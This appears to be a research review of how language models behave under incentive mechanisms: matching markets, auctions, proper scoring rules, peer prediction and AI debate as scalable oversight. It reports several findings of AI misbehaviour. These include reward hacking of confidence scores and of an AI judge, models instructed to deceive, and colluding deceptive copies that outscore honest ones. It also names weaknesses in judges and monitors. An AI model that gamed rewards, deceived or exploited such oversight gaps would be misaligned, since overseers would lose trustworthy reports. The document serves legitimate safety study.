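For the two versions of deferred acceptance, Hoshino and colleagues took their instructions and preferences from an experiment with people by Cerrone and colleagues. The figures come from markets in which a participant can gain by lying under the efficiency-adjusted version. The models were more truthful under the standard version, which is strategy-proof, as theory would suggest, but people had been more truthful under the efficiency-adjusted one. The comparison for random serial dictatorship is rougher because the instructions differed.

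Top trading cycles doesn't fit this pattern. GPT-5.2 was generally more truthful under it than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, but Gemini was generally less truthful, with rates mostly between 70% and 90%. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the models may have misunderstood the more complicated procedures or tried too hard to find a clever strategy. In several earlier experiments, people reported more truthfully under top trading cycles than under deferred acceptance, so a rule that people find easy may not be easy for a model.

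Under Boston's old rule, the models often misreported the preferences they had been given, and agents that did so often got better places, but under the efficiency-adjusted rule, misreporting often left the agent worse off. Models also misreported more when the market was described as being for jobs than for schools or nurseries, although the rules and preferences were the same.

The stability guarantee of deferred acceptance held up fairly well. At least 86% of its matchings were stable in every setting. When agents were instead paired at random and negotiated with each other, at most 60% of matchings were stable in any setting.

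### Sealed bids and rising prices

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested five models in auctions with three bidders. They told each bidder its value and instructed it to maximize expected profit. When one bidder's value was high, the others' values were more likely to be high too. The table gives the average distance between bids and true values, as a percentage of the average value. The researchers reconstructed the figures for human bidders from published summaries of earlier experiments.

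| Bidder | Second-price sealed bid | Ascending auction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | too few bids |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.4% | no bids |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.1% | too few bids |

GPT-4o and Claude did better in the ascending auction than in the sealed-bid one, as people do. Gemini improved in a version that did not show when other bidders dropped out. When the models erred in the sealed-bid auction, all five mostly bid below their value, whereas people tend to bid above it.

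Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found a likely reason in the short plans that models wrote before bidding. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit. This is sensible when winners pay their own bids, but pointless in a second-price auction. The ascending format largely removed the mistake. Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 bid an average of $5.30 below its value in sealed-bid auctions and $0.30 below in ascending ones.

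Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed-bid format and changed the prompt. Values ranged from $0 to $49, and with nothing added to the prompt, the average error was between $3.16 and $3.24, depending on the comparison group.

| Addition to the prompt | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Lays out what happens if the bid wins or loses | $1.29 |
| States that the bid decides whether the bidder wins, not the price | $1.95 |
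| Asks the model to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.07 |
| Asks the model to consider what the others will do | $3.93 |
| Tells the model to act as a risk-averse bidder | $4.71 |

The two helpful additions both explained why the model's own bid does not set the price, though their effects fall just short of conventional significance after correcting for all twenty prompts tested. Asking for more strategic thinking did not help, and thinking about opponents made bids worse. In deferred acceptance, a short statement that a rejection only sends an application to the next choice reduced the share of school pairs ranked in the wrong order from 4.2% to 0.2%. Some explanations of incentives therefore help models, whereas showing people the payoff numbers in the urn experiment made them less honest.

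An overseer could not have identified the successful prompts from the models' explanations. The worst-case prompt raised the share of plans that discussed the worst case from 2% to 43% but had no clear effect on bids. The statement about prices improved bids, but none of the 600 plans the models wrote with it in the prompt repeated the reason it contained.

A prompt that helps one model can harm another. Shah and colleagues described the sealed bid as an automatic exit price in an ascending auction. This wording, which helps people, reduced GPT-4o's error from 11.8% to 6.2% but raised Gemini's from 5.0% to 9.3%. More capable models may not need such help. Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made mistakes, and noted that models already close to truthful bidding have little room to improve.

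### Paying for accurate confidence

In these experiments, the model got its goal from a prompt. Developers can instead use a mechanism's payoff as the training reward, and they have tried this with proper scoring rules. A scoring rule grades a stated probability once the outcome is known, and it is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right, and the model states a confidence of q. The Brier score charges it (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The expected loss and its derivative are

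L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

L′(q) = −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p).

The derivative is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is smallest at q = p, where it equals p(1 − p). The urn experiment used the same formula, converted into a chance of winning a prize.

The Brier score alone would be a poor reward, because the model also chooses its answer. A model that has a 70% chance of being right and states 70% confidence receives an average penalty of 0.21. It can avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

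Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding one point for a correct answer. A model that states its true confidence p then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. The same bonus can fail under the logarithmic rule, where a model with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero it could get from a deliberate mistake.

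Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed paragraphs needed to answer two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of answers it got right at that confidence.

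| Reward in training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the training task, the model behaved much as the theorem predicts, with almost no loss of accuracy. On six other sets of questions, its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. The theorem describes what maximizes reward on the training questions and guarantees nothing about other questions. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question, the model sometimes gave contradictory answers probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

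Later work builds on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the combination of correctness and Brier score and also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends the theorem to reward functions in which the amount awarded for a correct answer varies with stated confidence, and demonstrates reward hacking of confidence scores on practical datasets. Researchers have also used the Brier score to train an estimator in a debate protocol.

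The main obstacle for oversight is that the grader has to know whether the answer was right. If the judge accepts a persuasive wrong answer 80% of the time, a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 80% confidence in that answer. The scoring rule is still proper, but it rewards the model for accurately predicting the judge's verdict rather than whether the answer is right.

### Paying for answers that predict other answers

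Peer prediction tries to do without correct answers altogether. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer the same question while another model, called the expert, estimates how likely each answer is. The score for a model s, judged against another model t, is

log P(t's answer, given s's answer) − log P(t's answer).

The mechanism scores s without anyone checking either s's answer or t's. Suppose the expert first gives t's answer a probability of 25%. If reading s's answer raises the probability to 50%, s earns log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 10%, s loses about 0.92.

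The proof relies on the logarithmic scoring rule, which is also proper. If the other models are honest and the expert knows how honest answers are related, an honest answer from s leads the expert to the correct probabilities for t's answer, and no other probabilities would score better on average. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher score. Honesty is not a dominant strategy, because the argument assumes the others are honest.

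Another equilibrium can give models exactly the same reward as the truthful one. If every model swapped "true" and "false", and the expert learned to expect this, each answer would predict the others just as well as before.

In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and instructed one to deceive. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as each copy. The researchers first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. This second stage worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

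Peer prediction also detected deception best when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. Ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models five to twenty times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than a hundred times the expert's size. The pattern also appeared when standard training on human feedback, rather than instructions to deceive, had made a model misleading. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert cannot work out the answer alone and so depends more on what it reads, which widens the difference between a helpful answer and a misleading one.

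The theorem does not fully explain these encouraging results. It assumes that the expert's probabilities are correct, yet in one test the peer-prediction scores had a weak positive correlation with correctness when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters and a negative one when it had 7 billion. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied by subject, at about 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues advise choosing the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers.

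They also prove a version for participants who disagree about how answers are related, but it needs a large and varied group. Suppose the two constants that measure disagreement both equal 1, there are four possible answers, and the designer accepts a gain from lying of up to 0.1. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

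The guarantee covers one participant lying alone. When two or three of the four participants were deceptive and the expert had 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones. Results were better with a much smaller expert, though mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. If a developer uses several copies of one model, whatever makes one copy lie may make all of them lie.

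### Textbook answers and trained behaviour

Good play in a well-known mechanism may come from knowledge of the literature. In Hoshino and colleagues' experiment, the models sometimes named the mechanism and its dominant strategy in their written reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither. In the ascending auctions, GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy without going through the sequence of prices, so the table shows no bids for it.

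GPT-5-mini also bid within 0.1% of the equilibrium in ordinary sealed-bid auctions, where the standard formula for three bidders is to bid two-thirds of one's value. It made substantial errors when an item was worth the same to everyone and each bidder had only a noisy estimate of its value. The winner of such an auction tends to be the bidder with the most optimistic estimate, and it is harder to work out how much to allow for this.

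A newly designed oversight scheme will have no such literature behind it. Hoshino and colleagues suggest publishing explanations of a mechanism's good properties so that future models will draw on them. That could improve behaviour, though published work also explains how to collude in a VCG auction. Publishing such explanations would also make experiments harder to interpret, since a model might report honestly only because papers recommend it. An experimenter could check for this by changing a familiar rule so that the textbook answer is wrong, such as by making the winner of a second-price auction also pay a tenth of their own bid. A model that still bid its full value would be repeating what it had learned about the standard auction.

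The market experiments also gave the models the goal that the theorem assumes. They tested whether a model can find the best strategy when told to maximize profit or get the best available place. They provide little evidence about a model with a different goal, such as hiding a capability from its evaluators.

Training a model on a mechanism's reward can produce quite different behaviour from describing the mechanism in a prompt. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis. Prompting experiments could therefore underestimate a mechanism that works well as a training reward.

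Experiments that don't train a model on a mechanism's reward could also overestimate the mechanism, because training gives a model many chances to discover a flaw in the reward. Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of scored answers, so their model could not try new ways of influencing the expert as it learned. Scoring new answers from the model throughout training would be a harder test of peer prediction.

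## Does debate help a judge when the debaters are not trained for it?

A debate theorem describes AIs that have already found their best strategies. Most experimenters instead take an existing language model, tell it which side to argue, and check whether a weaker judge picks the right answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only after the debaters have been trained to convergence on the judge's verdicts.

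The rules usually differ too. In most protocols with proofs, the debaters narrow their dispute to one small claim, and the judge rules only on that. Nearly all experiments use free-form debate, in which the debaters write whatever they think will persuade the judge, who weighs the whole transcript. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this format. The results of such experiments therefore don't confirm or refute a theorem, but they can show whether the theorems' assumptions are realistic, especially the assumption that the judge is right.

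### Debates about a hidden text

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for one or two turns about questions on a long story, and the debates did not make judges significantly more accurate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took questions from the same collection but hid the story from the judge and hired skilled debaters. Debate then beat consultancy, though it did not help when GPT-4 did the debating. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% without help, while AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively. Kenton and colleagues found that debate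 beat consultancy on all nine tasks they tried. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was at best slightly better than the judge answering alone.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) lists three possible reasons why the 2023 result differed from Parrish's: longer debates, the hidden story, and the judge's freedom to ask questions. Hiding the story makes the judge unusually easy to help, because a debater can show the judge a verified quotation that settles the question, and the judge needs no special skill to read it.

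These experiments mainly test the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The claim held in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where models were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive models. But both debaters could read the whole story, so the experiments provide little evidence about arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find.

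Consultancy was also an easy protocol to beat. The experimenters made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only 50% of the time. In the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that Khan and colleagues' AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its own answer, the judge found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. In the matching version of debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice.

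### A critic that classifies better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both advantages. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must find the rule behind a set of coloured grids. In debate, a strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and a critic read it and chose whether to agree. Both then made their case, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

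Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge who approved everything would look fairly accurate. The researchers therefore used macro-F1. For correct solutions, let precision P be the share of the judge's approvals that are right, and recall R the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The same formula gives an F1 for incorrect solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves every solution has an accuracy of 60.8%. Its macro-F1 is only 0.378, because its F1 is 0.756 for correct solutions and zero for incorrect ones.

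The table gives macro-F1 for each pair of models. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts, with the consultancy figure first and the debate figure second.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Judge checked for itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88%, 91% |
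| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99%, 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs, by 14 to 16 points, although a simpler prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7 points. In these three pairs, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. This is useful for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the mistake.

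In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, so it had little to add, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is more accurate than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says. This is a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairs. The two conditions also always held or failed together, so the experiment cannot show whether one would be enough.

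In every pair, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, yet two pairs gained nothing from debate. That advantage is therefore not enough to make debate helpful, and a developer considering debate would need to compare the critic with the judge directly, on problems with known answers.

Rebuttals did not measurably help the judges. Those who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as those who read the full debate, and in the successful pairs they reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. In the theorems, extra rounds let a weak judge settle a hard question because each round has to narrow the dispute, which Elasky and colleagues' rebuttals did not have to do.

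### Checking or copying

In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues were less confident that the judges were checking. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They wrote that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic. A judge that only copied the critic would score 1 and 0, so this one did overrule the critic fairly often. Critics also tend to be wrong on harder questions, which would lower the judge's recall anyway. Still, the high checking rates in the table come only from verdicts that turned out to be correct, so they don't show that the judge can catch a critic's mistake.

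If a judge only adopted the critic's opinion, a developer could use the critic alone. Oversight needs a judge because the critic may be lying, but the critics in this experiment had no reason to lie. They were free to agree with the proposer and earned nothing for winning. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments called the set-up a "scaffolded grader", and the researchers accepted that it was not adversarial. The experiment tests whether a weak judge can use good criticism, but not the assumption that competition makes debaters produce it.

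The same commenter worried that macro-F1 favours debate, because consultancy makes judges approve more often. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy rose by 8 to 11 percentage points in the three successful pairs.

The update also added mathematics problems, where the choice of baseline matters more. The "answer only" column shows how the judge performed when it saw the solution without any arguments.

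| Debaters and judge, mathematics | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

All three judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but only the first did better with debate than with the answer alone. Hearing only one side defend itself made these judges worse, and debate mostly reversed that effect. An experiment that compares debate only with consultancy can therefore make debate look more useful than it is.

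Results also depend heavily on design. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, partly because judges tended to accept a plausible argument when both sides were wrong.

### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

The theorems usually treat human judgment as correct, but people bring their own beliefs to a question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can overcome those beliefs. The study used 100 pairs of statements, written by the team, about ten scientific and technological topics. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up.

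Some participants chose which of two statements they thought was true, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single consultant, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Each person judged only one question, and about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. The p-values in the table are adjusted for the number of tests.

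| Protocol | Sample | Correct before | Correct after | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | The same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

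After the debate, 19 of the 92 judges switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it. Under consultancy, where judges heard from a single AI adviser, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. Yet consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger rise than debate produced. A supervisor who relied on a single AI adviser could therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate.

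The size of the benefit from debate is uncertain, and the evidence that debate moved judges toward the right answers is stronger than the evidence that it made them good judges. The judges who read debates started with accuracy well below 50%, which left them more room to improve. They ended with 53 right answers out of 92, and tossing a coin would do at least as well about 9% of the time. Their final accuracy was 9 percentage points higher than that of judges under consultancy, but with samples this small, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +24 points.

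After a debate, judges' confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. Among judges who had read a debate, either alone or before a group discussion, 61% were right overall, as were 75% of those who gave a confidence of at least 85. But only 28% of judgments were that confident, so a developer who accepted only those would need another way to settle most questions.

The experiment therefore tests whether human judgment is reliable enough for debate to work, and the results are only partly encouraging. It doesn't test whether the debaters' arguments were close to optimal. The debaters were following instructions, didn't know what the judge believed, and had no experience of which falsehoods people tend to accept. An AI that had learned to exploit people's biases might get very different results.

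### AI judges

Researchers often use AI judges because people are slow and expensive, and a developer might do the same in training. Carro and colleagues had several models judge the debates, first without special instructions and then with a prompt that gave the judge a true or false general belief about the topic. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Judge | No induced belief: before, after | Induced belief: before, after |
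| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9%, 90.4%* | 51.5%, 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9%, 96.0% | 52.5%, 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8%, 91.3% | 50.3%, 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4%, 84.9% | 53.8%, 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3%, 78.9% | 52.3%, 50.8% |

The small model Gemma-3-4B did much worse. Without an induced belief, its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading the debates.

Most of the larger models could already answer the questions correctly, so debate could add little. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would also explain the good results with hidden texts. The results with induced beliefs are harder to interpret. The model was told to adopt a point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that kept its answer may only have been following instructions.

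The paper found that debate did no better than consultancy for AI judges, but the researchers tried consultancy with only one of those judges, Claude Sonnet 4. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that debate beat consultancy for every type of judge they tried, human or AI, on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time with debate when the debaters knew the persona. This experiment also tested whether judges with prior beliefs could recognise the truth when the debaters had no reward for winning.

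The judge's ability also matters when the judge has no induced belief. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) ran debates on questions about common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading judges. The researchers assume, as the theorems do, that the two debaters really oppose each other. Two copies of one model might not do so.

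### Panels of judges

A panel can correct individual errors if its members don't all make the same ones. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The voting results for people are close to this. But Carro and colleagues formed these voting groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate in their other experiments, so the result is a new analysis of the same judgments, not separate confirmation. In groups that discussed the question after the debate, accuracy did not improve; it was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

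Panels of AI judges, all with induced beliefs, gained less from voting. A vote among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it, which is not a significant change. Requiring the three to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Seven copies were no better than three. But discussion helped panels of seven judges that mixed models and personas, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

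Discussion among copies of one judge mostly produced conformity. In panels of three, minority judges who had been given a true belief abandoned it 25.8% of the time, compared with only 17.7% for those given a false belief. This pattern reversed in mixed panels. Adding more copies of one judge is therefore a poor substitute for the infallible judge in the theorems, because the copies tend to share their mistakes.

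### When two experts disagree

In the experiments so far, researchers usually assigned the debaters' positions or let a critic react to one answer. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. They gave the models' arguments to two much weaker judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

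| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which the models could change their minds | 62.1% |

Judges scored higher with debate than without help, but learning the two models' answers would have helped a great deal on its own. A judge who tossed a coin between those answers would be right half the time, and these judges did no better, so on average the debates gave them no useful information about which model to believe. With one of the two pairs of models, the researchers also tried a stronger judge, GPT-4, and ranked the three judges by how well they did without help. Discussion beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges, but debate beat discussion by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger ranks.

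Jiang and colleagues also prove that discussion beats debate if the judge is weak enough and the two models have a good sense of when they are right. A judge with no ability can only guess between two opposing sides. If the models agree on an answer, the judge can accept it and be right whenever the models are. In the experiment, the models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 605 out of 607 times.

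This theorem assumes that the models are honestly looking for the truth, and Jiang and colleagues say that neither method is safe if they are not. The judge does almost no supervising under this scheme. Even with honest models, always believing the more accurate model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than discussion was.

The poor debate result is evidence about debates in which a judge has to assess a whole argument on graduate-level science. It doesn't test the protocols that would reduce the argument to a claim the judge can check. A test of those protocols would also need questions on which a dishonest debater can hide a flaw that its opponent cannot find. In an online comment, Irving said the experiments since the original debate paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He hopes researchers will build datasets designed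 to reveal it and run more experiments with people.

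## What happens when models are trained by debate

A proof that a debate game has an honest equilibrium doesn't show that training will find it. The game of matching pennies illustrates the difference. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. But players who keep switching to the best reply to each other's last choice never settle into this equilibrium. If the player who wants a match plays heads, the other switches to tails, the first follows to tails, the second goes back to heads, and the cycle continues.

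In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces many answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with above-average reward more likely. In debate training, each debater's reward depends on an opponent that is changing at the same time, so each can keep adapting to the other.

Training should reach honesty more easily when honesty is a dominant strategy, because no change in the opponent can make dishonesty the better choice. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice's rewards favour honesty only if Bob has already found a good reply to her current strategy. The developer therefore has to let Bob adapt each time Alice changes. If Bob adapts too slowly, training may teach Alice tricks that work only on an outdated opponent.

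Training may not favor a strategy even if it is dominant, because a dominant strategy only has to do as well as the alternatives. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, Alice says how many of 99 papers support an assumption. An untrained Bob might always check the first paper she names. Alice would then win every time if she told the truth about that paper and lied about the others, just as she would if she were honest about all of them. Her reward doesn't discourage the lies until Bob learns to check other papers.

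### Learning from verdicts alone

Debate theorems usually assume that the debaters already know how the judge would rule on any exchange. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two debaters, Alice and Bob, face a series of yes-or-no questions. For each one, Alice proposes an answer, the two argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the correct answer, so they must learn what is true from the verdicts. Each false answer that Alice proposes counts as a mistake.

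In one example, Alice and Bob debate the same question repeatedly. Alice can support her answer with either of two arguments. One is decisive, so the judge reaches the right verdict whatever Bob replies. The other leaves the judge unsure, and the judge then sides with Bob. Alice knows neither the right answer nor which argument is decisive, so she has four combinations of answer and argument to try. She keeps using a combination until it loses.

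If Bob always disagrees with her, every combination except the right one loses, and she finds the right one after 1.5 losses on average. If Bob always agrees, she has at least a 1 in 4 chance of settling on the wrong answer with the weak argument, and she then wins every round despite being wrong.

A Bob who wants only to limit his losses in the worst case has no reason to prefer disagreeing. In the worst case, Alice already has the decisive argument, and he loses every round whatever he does. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose judging him by his regret, which counts only the losses he could have avoided. This gives a simple bound:

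mistakes ≤ Alice's losses + Bob's regret.

Bob can always refute a false answer, so each time Alice gives one, either he refutes it and she loses, or he fails to and his regret increases.

Even with this objective, opposing debaters can keep making mistakes that cooperating debaters would avoid. In a second example, the judge always announces the right answer to one special question, whatever the debaters argue. The answer to every other question is no, but to prove it Alice has to guess which of two arguments works, so a competent Bob beats her half the time. Suppose Alice tosses a coin whenever the special question comes up and never learns from the verdicts. She loses half of those rounds too, which is no worse than her unavoidable losses on the other questions, so her worst case is as good as anyone's and she counts as optimal under the theory. If the special question keeps coming up,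 she is wrong half the time forever. Two debaters who shared the aim of making few mistakes would be wrong at most once, because they would learn the answer from the first verdict.

This failure depends on judging debaters by their worst case. Ordinary RL rewards each win, so it would probably teach Alice the answer to the special question quickly. The example shows that a worst-case guarantee for each debater doesn't ensure that they learn the truth, but it is weak evidence that adversarial training fails in practice. Lechner and colleagues suggest exploring training with cooperating agents. For oversight, that would require two AIs that both already aim to find the truth, which a developer usually can't assume.

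Their result about judges' errors is more worrying. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best cooperating pair would make with a perfect judge on the worst possible series of questions. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, there are problems on which every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to dk. Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average. A learner who sees an answer after every question, with k of those answers wrong, can limit its mistakes to roughly k + √(kd) + d. With d = 10 and k = 100, and leaving out constant factors, that is about 140 mistakes, compared with 1,000 for a learner who relies on the judge's verdicts.

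The proof treats the two debaters as one learner, but it also applies to debaters who oppose each other, because a cooperating pair could always copy what two opponents would do. It describes a worst case, in which the judge's errors fall where they do the most damage, so occasional random errors may do much less harm. But a debater who learns to provoke errors will produce something closer to the worst case.

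### Debate training with a weaker judge

In early attempts to train debaters, researchers used questions about long stories and assigned each debater an answer to defend. A 2023 attempt by Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported an improvement the following year.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked whether debate makes a judge harder to exploit. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The model in training was similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The tasks were math problems resembling those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students.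 The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The model started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

In each debate, Alice wrote a solution and Bob critiqued it. The judge read both and decided, eight separate times, whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. One model played both parts and learned from both. In the baseline, the judge ruled on Alice's solution without a critique. A third version rewarded Alice for matching the correct answer. In the other two, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

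To measure how well the judge told right from wrong, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and FP be the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge approves, and TN and FN the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions that it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose Alice writes 100 solutions, of which 75 are correct. At first the judge approves 70 correct solutions and 10 incorrect ones, for an MCC of 0.58. After more training, Alice still gets 75 right, but the judge approves all 75 and 20 incorrect ones. Her average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.95 although her mathematics is no better, and the MCC falls to 0.40. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign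 of reward hacking.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Later in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge reads only the solution | 72.6% | Reward kept rising while accuracy fell |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held up, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

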